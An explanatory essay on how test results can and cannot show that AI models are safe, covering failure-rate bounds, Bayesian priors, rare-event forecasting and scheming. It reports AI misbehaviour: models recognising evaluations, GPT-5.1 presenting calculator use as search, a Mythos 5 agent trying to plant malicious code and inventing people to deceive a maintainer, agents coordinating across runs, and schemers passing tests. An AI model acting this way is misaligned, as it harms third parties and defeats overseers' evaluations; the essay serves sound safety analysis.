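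Greenblatt points out that an 80 per cent chance of safety may be much easier to achieve than being very sure of safety in 80 per cent of possible worlds. Imagine 100 models that look alike before testing, of which 80 are safe. A company would start out 80 per cent confident in each one. If no test can tell them apart, its confidence stays at 80 per cent and it can't meet a 0.25 per cent limit on risk for any of them. If a test separates them almost perfectly, the company can be nearly certain about the 80 safe models and hold back the rest. To meet a strict limit, a company therefore needs evidence that would look different if the model were dangerous, and Greenblatt doubts that existing tests for scheming (a model hiding its real aims) are good enough.

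Greenblatt gave companies a less than 20 per cent chance of producing such safety cases if, within four years, they built AI that outperforms top human experts. He also thought that a company notably more responsible than its rivals probably shouldn't pause just because it lacked a safety case, since it could use its own systems to reduce the danger from its rivals' systems. If development will continue anyway, he considers an estimate of the risk more useful than an argument designed only to show that the risk is below a limit.

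## What tests without failures can show

Before release, most of what a developer knows about a model's behaviour comes from tests. Suppose a model passes all 300 tests for some harmful behaviour. A model that fails once in a thousand uses would also pass all 300 about three times in four. To learn anything from the result, the developer has to work out which failure rates it is evidence against.

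### The bound after a clean record

Let *p* be the failure rate. The chance of passing one test is 1 − *p*, and if the tests are independent, the chance of passing *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record is. At some failure rate the chance of a clean record is exactly 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Statisticians call this value the upper bound on the failure rate at the 95 per cent confidence level. If the true failure rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures in the tests would have been less than 5 per cent.

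A simpler formula works when *n* is large. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*, the bound is about 3/*n*. For 300 clean tests, the exact formula gives 0.99 per cent and the approximation gives 1 per cent.

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean tests needed | Failures expected in a billion uses at that rate |
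|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

Testing cannot practically show that a system meets a very strict target. The earlier example had a billion uses a year and a limit of one in ten million on the annual probability of catastrophe. Even if only one harmful output in ten thousand leads to catastrophe, the failure rate has to be below 10⁻¹² to meet that limit. Showing this would take three trillion tests without a failure, or about 95 years at a thousand tests a second.

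A model's true failure rate also has to be far below the bound for the model to have a good chance of passing the required tests. If the true rate is one in a million, the model has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 3 million tests without a failure. For a 95 per cent chance, the rate would have to be about one in 58 million. A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer would need about 4.7 million tests in total, with no other failures, to support the same claim.

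### What the 95 per cent refers to

A 95 per cent confidence level describes the method of calculating bounds. If many testers use the method on many systems, at least 95 per cent of their bounds will be at or above the true failure rate of the system tested. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, contrast the confidence level with the probability, given the test results, that the failure rate is below the bound. They say the two have "radically different meanings", although people base decisions on both.

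Suppose that, of 1,000 models, 990 fail exactly 1 per cent of the time and ten never fail. Each takes 300 tests. All ten good models pass every test, and so do about 49 of the faulty ones, by luck. For each of these 59 models, the method gives an upper bound of 0.99 per cent. That bound is too low for the 49 faulty models, so it is wrong for about 83 per cent of the models that pass every test.

Yet about 95 per cent of the bounds over all 1,000 models are right, as the method guarantees. The other 941 or so models failed at least one test, so their bounds were correctly above 1 per cent. But a board deciding whether to release a model with a clean record cares about the 59, and the share of those that are faulty depends on how common faulty models were to begin with. If half of the 1,000 had been good, about 95 per cent of the models with clean records would have been good too. The board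 can't tell from the tests alone which situation it is in. To get a credence, it has to use Bayes' theorem to combine the test results with what it believed beforehand.

Even a well-founded 95 per cent credence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent would not be a 95 per cent credence that the system is safe, because a system that gave dangerous help once in every 200 requests would have a failure rate of 0.5 per cent.

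### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

The same arithmetic applies to older safety-critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that some of these had to have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take 340 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that testing alone could not justify confidence that a system met such requirements.

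In the same year, Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and rejected two ways around it. One was to extrapolate from the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers fix its faults, but they showed that this still requires too much testing. The other was to run several separately written versions of a program side by side. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But the developer has to show that the failures are independent, and testing that at such low rates is about as hard as testing the whole system directly. An AI developer has the same problem if it multiplies the failure rate of a model's training by that of its monitor.

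Self-driving cars have a less demanding target. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was at least as safe. This is the 3/*n* rule with each mile counted as a test. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

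By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). Even if nobody had died in those miles, the upper bound on its fatality rate would have been about 14 times the human rate. Waymo had also driven more than 10 billion simulated miles, but those are evidence of safety only to the extent that the simulation resembles real roads.

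Companies look for more frequent events to count, such as a human driver taking over from the car. Zhao and colleagues warn that fewer takeovers do not show that the car has become safer. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more, pay less attention and fail to take over when they should. If a car does kill someone, the company has to redesign it, and the miles driven by the old version may no longer be relevant.

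### How frontier AI breaks the assumptions

An AI developer can run tests much faster than a car maker can drive miles. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions of queries a day. For a behaviour that shows up in a single answer, 3 million tests would be a small fraction of one day's traffic. The assumptions behind the formula are therefore often a bigger obstacle than the number of tests. The formula assumes that the tests are independent, that they are drawn from the same mix of situations as real use, and that the system stays the same.

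**Models can recognise tests.** In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled almost 100 per cent of traditional evaluations as evaluations, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. GPT-5.2 could therefore have behaved differently in the tests, though this result doesn't show that it did. Suppose a model passes 300 tests, but it misbehaves only in conversations it doesn't classify as tests, and it recognises 297 of the 300. Only the other three tests provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the upper bound on its failure rate there rises from 1 per cent to 63 per cent. If it recognises all 300, the tests set no bound on that rate.

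Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that evaluators are losing the ability to test models that believe they are unobserved. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue some very long-term goal. But he said it is very difficult to make sure that we can learn much from the results about settings that were not tested.

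OpenAI's remedy is to build tests from real conversations. Its researchers take recent ones, remove the old model's last answer and have the new model replace it. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of these tests as evaluations, almost the same share as for real traffic. Before releasing GPT-5.4, the researchers recorded predictions of how often it would show each of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and they made similar predictions for earlier models in retrospect. Overall, half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate seen after release, though the largest errors could be roughly ten times bigger.

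This is much better evidence than a set of invented prompts, but OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a billion messages would contain 5,000 failures.

**Attackers don't choose their prompts at random.** They look for the prompts that work best, whereas random tests measure the average failure rate. Suppose one prompt in a billion always gets past a model's safeguards. Three million random tests would almost certainly miss it. Once somebody finds it and posts it online, the failure rate depends on how many people copy it. An attacker can also keep trying a prompt that usually fails. If it works once in 1,000 attempts, 3,000 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, by the same arithmetic as the 3/*n* rule. Jones and colleagues found that the risk across many attempts can be high even when no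 single prompt works reliably.

**Tests can depend on one another, often because of how people write them.** If a developer takes 30 prompts and rewords each one ten times, it has 300 tests. But if the ten versions of a prompt always pass or fail together, they count as one test, so the developer has only 30 and the upper bound is 9.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. With agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), one test can also change the next. In a UK government evaluation in July 2026, agents could use the open internet, and one of them left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and followed those instructions.

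**Developers keep changing the system.** OpenAI's study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, spanning GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. A new kind of misbehaviour appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. This behaviour had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study, and even a million clean conversations with GPT-5 would not have protected against it. OpenAI later simulated its employees using GPT-5.5 for coding and found the model more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

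New tools and new users can matter as much as a new model, since people give a more capable system different work. OpenAI found that using the most recent conversations reduces the error from such changes. The simulation caused more of the error than these changes did, especially where the error was largest. This is encouraging because engineers can improve the simulation.

The formula also holds only if reviewers notice every failure. If they miss a fifth of failures at random, the developer needs only a quarter more tests to get the same bound. But more tests won't help if reviewers miss a whole kind of failure. OpenAI relies partly on reading the model's written reasoning to find misbehaviour, and it warns that this may stop working if future models reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

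### Ten runs out of 122

The July evaluation shows how much conclusions depend on these assumptions when there are failures to count. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs (*Incident Report*, 2026). AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations, spread across ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

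Ten failures in 122 runs is a rate of 8.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.0 to 14.6 per cent. The lower limit is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing ten or more failures is 2.5 per cent, and the upper limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing ten or fewer is 2.5 per cent.

But this average combines models that behaved very differently. AISI attributes two of the actions to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 to Mythos 5, so the remaining nine runs were of Mythos 5.

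| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 6.6% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

(The last figure for the five other models is the bound for a clean record, 1 − 0.05^(1/44).) The overall 8.2 per cent depends on how AISI divided the runs among the models, and would have been higher if AISI had given more of them to Mythos 5. The five other models had 44 clean runs between them, about nine each, so the table gives little evidence about any one of them. At the rate in the first row, a tester who ran Mythos 5 only ten times would have had about a one in ten chance of seeing nothing wrong.

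All these intervals assume that the runs were independent, but they weren't. According to AISI, the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent, and later agents reused what it had left behind. Suppose, as an extreme case, that eight of the nine bad Mythos 5 runs went wrong only because of the first. Leaving out those eight gives one bad run in 35, and an interval from 0.1 to 15 per cent. The evidence that Mythos 5 would do this without another agent's help could therefore be much weaker than nine independent bad runs out of 43 would provide. This is little reassurance for a developer that plans to run many agents at once, because its agents could influence one another too.

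The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had not told them to use the live internet only for the task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going outside the intended scope, although agents also misbehaved in runs without this mistake. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found attacks on real targets entirely unsurprising given open internet access and no filters.

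So the interval applies, at most, to further runs of the same models, in the same proportions, on the same two challenges and with the same settings. We can't use it to estimate how often Mythos 5 would attack somebody in ordinary use. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts, or how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. The 8.2 per cent is also likely to be higher than the rate across all evaluations, because we chose to look at this evaluation after something went wrong in it.

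On the other hand, an evaluation with no recorded failures may still have had some if nobody has searched its transcripts for them. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It discovered the incident because its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. It found the other cases by going back through the transcripts, and it is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that people may have missed.

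### Forecasting from near misses

The zero-failure bound counts every pass equally, even though some passes are much closer to failure than others. A model may refuse every wording of a dangerous request when each is tried once, yet give the harmful answer to one wording once in 10,000 attempts and to another once in a billion. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, use these differences in probability to forecast failures that no test has produced.

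They begin with the probability that a given query produces the harmful behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. They measure it for each query in a test set, either by sampling many answers or by reading the model's own probabilities for a particular harmful text. Then they look at how the highest elicitation probability grows as the set gets larger. Their method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

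*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

and fits a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger set. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample, and is an assumption about how rare queries behave.

An example with made-up numbers shows what the line implies. Suppose the worst of 100 queries succeeds once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶), and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line in *ψ* means that it shrinks by a third again each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

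| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 |

A developer that sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failures. It could still forecast that somebody with 100,000 queries will find one that causes a failure about once in 60 attempts. But the forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the worst of the 1,000 queries had caused a failure once in 30,000 attempts instead of once in 10,000, the forecast would be about once in 310 attempts.

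Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from small subsets and checked the forecasts against the larger sets. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 86 per cent of the time.

Across a wider range of settings, 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the danger 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the main method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release a model it should have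 held back.

They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under many sets of instructions. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in more open-ended situations.

Forecasts like these could warn a developer of a problem before release, but they are much weaker evidence that there is no problem. Most of the experiments went two or three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend to such scales with only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, since in one of their experiments, forecasts further ahead overestimated the true probability by more. The experiments also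 drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers.

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of these forecasts on 2026 models. Later researchers have mostly worked on measuring small probabilities directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to do this for a single query. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample from that version, and correct for the difference. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents another direct method and suggests that its estimates could be used as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

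Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for rare behaviour in stages, without access to a model's internals. At each stage, they keep the prompts that produce the most extreme answers and generate variations on them. If each stage keeps the most extreme tenth, prompts that survive five stages represent about 1 in 100,000 of the original mix. With as few as 200 evaluations, they could estimate how often a model produces extremely long answers, which are more a financial problem than a catastrophic one. Their tests included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimates varied substantially with the starting mix of prompts, and they warn against treating them as rates in real use.

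None of these methods will reliably find a failure whose cause is absent from the tests. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Before then, its answers to ordinary queries might contain no near misses to extrapolate from. Hilton thinks methods that examine a model's internal workings are more promising for such cases. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) found that two methods of this general kind beat simple sampling, but only in small models with one to four layers.

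## Combining test results with prior belief

In the earlier example of 1,000 models that each took 300 tests, good models made up 1 per cent of the total and about 17 per cent of those that passed every test. A developer with one new model can do the same calculation, but it has no population to count, so it replaces the 1 per cent with its prior credence that the model is good.

### Updating by odds

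A person's prior is her credence in a claim before she sees a piece of evidence, and her posterior is her credence afterwards. Bayes' theorem relates the two and is simplest to state in odds, the ratio of the probability that the claim is true to the probability that it is false. A credence of 20 per cent, for example, corresponds to odds of 1 to 4.

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

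The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In the example of the 1,000 models, a good model never fails, so it passes all 300 tests. A faulty one fails 1 per cent of the time, so it passes all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.049, or about 20. The prior odds that a model was good were 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are about 20 to 99, which is a credence of 17 per cent.

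Someone who began at even odds would end at 20 to 1, or 95 per cent. These two people still disagree about the model, but they can agree that the tests multiply the odds by 20. Another 300 clean tests, if independent of the earlier ones, would multiply the odds by 20 again and take the more sceptical person to about 81 per cent.

### A prior over failure rates

An assessor would rarely think that a failure rate must be either zero or exactly 1 per cent. She can instead spread her credence over every value between 0 and 1. Statisticians often use a Beta distribution for this because it is easy to update. It has two parameters, α and β, and gives each failure rate *p* a weight proportional to

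*p*^(α − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(β − 1)

A pass multiplies the weight on each failure rate *p* by 1 − *p*, which adds 1 to β, and a failure multiplies it by *p*, which adds 1 to α. The starting values of α and β therefore act like counts of imagined earlier failures and passes, and the average failure rate is α/(α + β). Setting both to 1 makes all failure rates equally likely before testing, which is the assumption behind Laplace's rule.

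*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses Beta priors to represent the beliefs of people assessing a safety system that should fail at most once in 10,000 uses. An assessor with one of these priors, with α = 0.1 and β = 1,000, is 83 per cent sure that the system meets the target before seeing any test results. The table compares her confidence that the system meets the target with that of someone who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely.

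| Independent tests, all clean | All failure rates equally likely | α = 0.1, β = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 83% |
| 300 | 3% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 98% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

After 300 tests without a failure, one assessor thinks the system almost certainly misses the target and the other thinks it probably meets it, and neither has made a mistake. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses and one that fails once in a million are both likely to pass 300 tests, so the record does little to settle the disagreement. The two assessors need tens of thousands of tests to agree.

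If one of the 10,000 tests had failed, one of them would have a credence of 26 per cent instead of 63, and the other would have a credence of 63 per cent instead of 98.

Two priors with the same average failure rate can also give different answers. With α = 2 and β = 20,000, the average failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the same as with α = 0.1 and β = 1,000, but the assessor starts out only 60 per cent sure that the system meets the target.

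Zhao and colleagues object that specifying a complete prior distribution usually requires more knowledge than the assessor has. She may have good reasons to be 80 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but no reason to prefer one distribution that fits this belief over another. The choice of distribution can determine the conclusion when there are few failures or none, although plentiful data would make it unimportant.

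### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have a method for this situation called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the part of her prior that she can defend, then uses the complete prior that is least favourable to the system while still consistent with that part. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) explains that caution is particularly appropriate for catastrophes because an operator will in effect only ever collect data without catastrophic failures, so the evidence will always look favourable.

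Suppose the assessor has credence *q* that the failure rate is at most *e*, but doesn't say how that credence is spread between 0 and *e*, or how the remaining 1 − *q* is spread above *e*. After *n* independent tests without a failure, the board wants to know how confident it can be that the failure rate is at most *b*, where *b* is larger than *e*. We can derive the worst case in three steps.

1. A system with failure rate *p* passes all *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls as *p* rises.
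2. The credence *q* has to lie between 0 and *e*, and all of it supports the board's claim. It supports the claim least if it lies where a clean record is least probable, which is at *e* itself.
3. The credence 1 − *q* has to lie above *e*. Between *e* and *b* it would support the claim, and far above *b* the clean record would almost eliminate it. It counts against the claim most if it lies just above *b*.

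The least favourable prior therefore contains only two failure rates, *e* and a value just above *b*. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior confidence that the failure rate is at most *b*:

*q*(1 − *e*)ⁿ / [*q*(1 − *e*)ⁿ + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

Every other prior that fits the assessor's statement gives at least this much confidence.

Take an assessor who is 90 per cent sure that a system never fails in the relevant way, so that *q* = 0.9 and *e* = 0. The board's bound *b* is 1 in 10,000, and the system passes 10,000 tests. A system failing at that rate would pass them all with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.368. The posterior confidence is

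0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.368) ≈ 0.96

The assessor supplied most of this figure herself, as other values of *q* make clear.

| Prior confidence *q* that the system never fails | After 10,000 clean tests | After 30,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 69% | 99.96% |
| 50% | 73% | 95% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 96% | 99.5% | over 99.99% |

Few people would be 90 per cent sure that a frontier model never fails. If the assessor is instead 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, her posterior confidence falls only from 96.1 to 95.7 per cent. But she then can't use clean tests to support any bound below 1 in 100,000, because in the worst case all of that 90 per cent belief lies exactly at that rate.

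Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars, for which RAND's calculation had required 275 million miles without a death. Someone who is already 90 per cent confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles to be 95 per cent confident that they are at least as safe. Someone who starts at 10 per cent confidence needs 476 million. So the conservative method sometimes requires less testing than the standard one.

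This caution lowers the confidence that the assessor with α = 0.1 and β = 1,000 can claim. Her complete prior implies about a 66 per cent credence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. If she can defend only that statement, 10,000 clean tests give her at least 83 per cent confidence that the system meets the target, compared with 98 per cent under her complete prior. The 15-point difference comes from the shape of the prior, which she may have chosen for convenience.

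### Worst cases for other claims

A board may care less about a bound on the failure rate than about whether the next thousand uses will all go well. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to such claims. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into intervals and states her credence in each. Every complete prior consistent with those credences defines a separate Bayesian inference problem, and the task is to find the worst answer among them.

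Salako and Muhammad start from the result that we can find the worst case by treating the credence in each interval as if it all lay at a single point. The assessor then only has to find one point per interval, instead of searching through infinitely many curves. They prove which points give the worst case for the chance of future uses without failure, both when no tests failed and when some did.

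They compare the worst case with the prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely. Under that prior, 4,602 clean uses are enough to be 99 per cent confident that the next 46 will also be clean, or about 82 per cent confident about the next 1,000. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, she needs about 39,000 to 52,000 clean uses to support the same claims, depending on the claim and on where she sets the boundaries between the ranges.

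The least favourable prior depends on the claim. A prior that is pessimistic about a bound on the failure rate may not be the most pessimistic about the next thousand uses, so a developer can't call its prior "conservative" without saying which claim it is for. Salako and Muhammad also stress that such a prior does not describe what the assessor believes. It treats only two or three failure rates as possible, which nobody believes.

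A vague prior can become useless after one failure. Suppose the assessor has said only that she is 90 per cent sure the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and the system then fails once. In the worst case, she had placed all of that 90 per cent on a failure rate of zero, which the failure has ruled out, and the other 10 per cent on a system that nearly always fails. The guaranteed probability that future uses will go well is then zero, however many successes she has seen. To avoid this, she needs evidence for a more detailed statement, such as how likely the failure rate is to lie in each of three intervals.

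### More clean tests, less confidence

These calculations assume independent tests. Salako and Zhao drop that assumption by adding a second unknown, the probability λ that a failure is followed by another. If λ equals the failure rate, the tests are independent. If λ is higher, failures come in clusters, and so do passes. When λ = 1, a system either passes every test or fails every one. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would then pass any number of tests with probability 0.9999.

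A simplified example shows what this does to an assessor's confidence. Suppose she has the following credences:

- 90 per cent that the failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the tests are independent;
- 5 per cent that the failure rate is just above 1 in 10,000 and the tests are independent;
- 5 per cent that the failure rate is just above 1 in 10,000 and λ = 1.

Her confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 starts at 90 per cent and rises to about 93 per cent after 20,000 clean tests. It then falls to 87 per cent after 100,000 tests, 47 per cent after 300,000 and less than 0.1 per cent after a million.

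The decline is odd but correct. A good system with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 should have failed about ten times in a million tests, so a clean record is better explained by tests that can't produce a failure. Salako and Zhao mention that the tests may be unrepresentatively easy, or that whoever marks them may be missing the failures. They prove that worst-case confidence eventually falls to zero whenever the assessor's prior for the failure rate is a continuous curve and she allows any chance that the tests are positively correlated.

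The conclusion is different if she thinks the system might be perfect. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao consider a nuclear safety system simple enough to contain no faults. A perfect system would also produce an endless clean record, so clean tests no longer reduce her confidence. They still can't make her certain, because they never rule out the rival explanation. If the 90 per cent in the example were her confidence that the system never fails, that confidence would level off at about 95 per cent.

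Some failures can be reassuring. If exactly one test in 100,000 fails, the explanation with λ = 1 is ruled out, because it implies that every test would have failed. The assessor's confidence is then over 99.9 per cent, compared with 87 per cent if every test passes. More failures would soon cancel this benefit, and Salako and Zhao find that each additional one greatly increases the testing needed. But an AI developer whose tests have never caught a failure should probably check whether they can, for example by planting failures for the graders to find.

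### Tests that a schemer would pass

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines scheming as performing well in training in order to gain power later, for the model itself or for other AIs. He put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model that understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than people. A schemer would try to pass tests of its motives in order to look trustworthy.

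Suppose a model that isn't scheming passes such a test 99 per cent of the time. How reassuring a pass should be then depends on how often a scheming model would pass. The last column uses Carlsmith's 25 per cent as the prior probability of scheming.

| Chance that a schemer passes | Likelihood ratio in favour of "not scheming" | Probability of scheming after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.04 | 24% |
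| 50% | 2 | 14% |
| 10% | 10 | 3.3% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.3% |

A schemer that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will pass at least as often as it recognises one. This is a concern for current tests, because *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), citing Anthropic, describes a model that almost never misbehaved in its evaluations but often recognised them.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the extreme case formally. If an aligned model and a misaligned one would produce every result an evaluator can observe with the same probability, every result has a likelihood ratio of 1, and more tests of the same kind won't help tell them apart. To show that such a misaligned model is possible, he trained a small model, based on Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when its instructions contained explicit signs of an evaluation and to behave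 differently when they didn't. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models. He adds that tests remain useful for finding failures and for measuring behaviour under the tested conditions.

Doubt about whether the tests work also limits how much passing them can show. Suppose a developer has a large set of tests that would almost certainly expose a schemer if they work, but there is a 10 per cent chance that a schemer could see through all of them. A schemer then has at least a 10 per cent chance of passing the whole set, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 10, however many tests of that kind the developer adds. Lowering the probability of scheming from 25 per cent to 0.25 per cent takes a ratio of about 133, so the chance that the whole approach fails would have to be below 1 per cent.

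Greenblatt's estimates follow a similar pattern. He could imagine lowering his own probability of scheming to around 3 per cent if the model's architecture, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models all looked favourable. He gave roughly a 15 per cent chance that the evidence would turn out that well. To meet his 0.25 per cent limit on existential risk, a developer would still need a further factor of about 13. (In exact odds, going from 3 to 0.25 per cent takes a factor of 12.3.)

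The developer can get some or all of that factor by arguing for control instead of giving evidence that the model is honest. Control means that the developer's safeguards would prevent a disaster even if the model were scheming. It leaves the probability of scheming at 3 per cent but reduces the chance that scheming leads to catastrophe. If safeguards would stop 12 out of 13 attempts that would otherwise succeed, the risk from scheming falls to about 0.23 per cent. For AI that outperforms top human experts, Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 40 per cent chance that a company couldn't achieve even a tenfold reduction without becoming uncompetitive.

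### Where a prior for a new model can come from

In conventional engineering, assessors can often support a prior with evidence other than the tests. Salako and Muhammad list three sources: successful operation in other settings, detailed analysis of parts of the code, and the quality of the development process. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on a simple subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop. The subsystem needn't use machine learning, so engineers can verify it by ordinary methods.

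Little of this carries over to a frontier model, because nobody can verify a neural network in the same way. A developer may be able to verify the software that cuts a model off from the internet or limits which tools it can use. That could support a strong prior against harms that require internet access or the blocked tools, but not against the model giving a user harmful instructions.

The previous model's record is another possible source for the prior belief, but evaluators have to decide which earlier cases are comparable. The record can also lack a new problem, as with OpenAI's calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1.

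Priors for scheming have so far come mainly from argument. Carlsmith reasons that if good training performance helps a model gain power later, a wide variety of goals would lead it to scheme. But a schemer has to do extra reasoning that may worsen its performance, so training may select against scheming. His 25 per cent is a rough judgement of how these considerations balance, and another careful person could reach a very different figure.

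People can still revise such a prior as they learn more. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, an online essay, puts the chance of scheming at about 15 per cent for the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold, where its author might have said 25 per cent in 2022. The main reason is that reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 write out long chains of thought, and these show no scheming in ordinary training, even in a version whose developers had not pushed it to make its reasoning look harmless. The change implies a likelihood ratio of only about 1.9. A commenter replied that one OpenAI model does try, explicitly and at length, to guess how its training will reward it, and suspected that R1 doesn't scheme because it has no hidden long-term goals. If so, R1's good behaviour is weak evidence about a later model that does have them.

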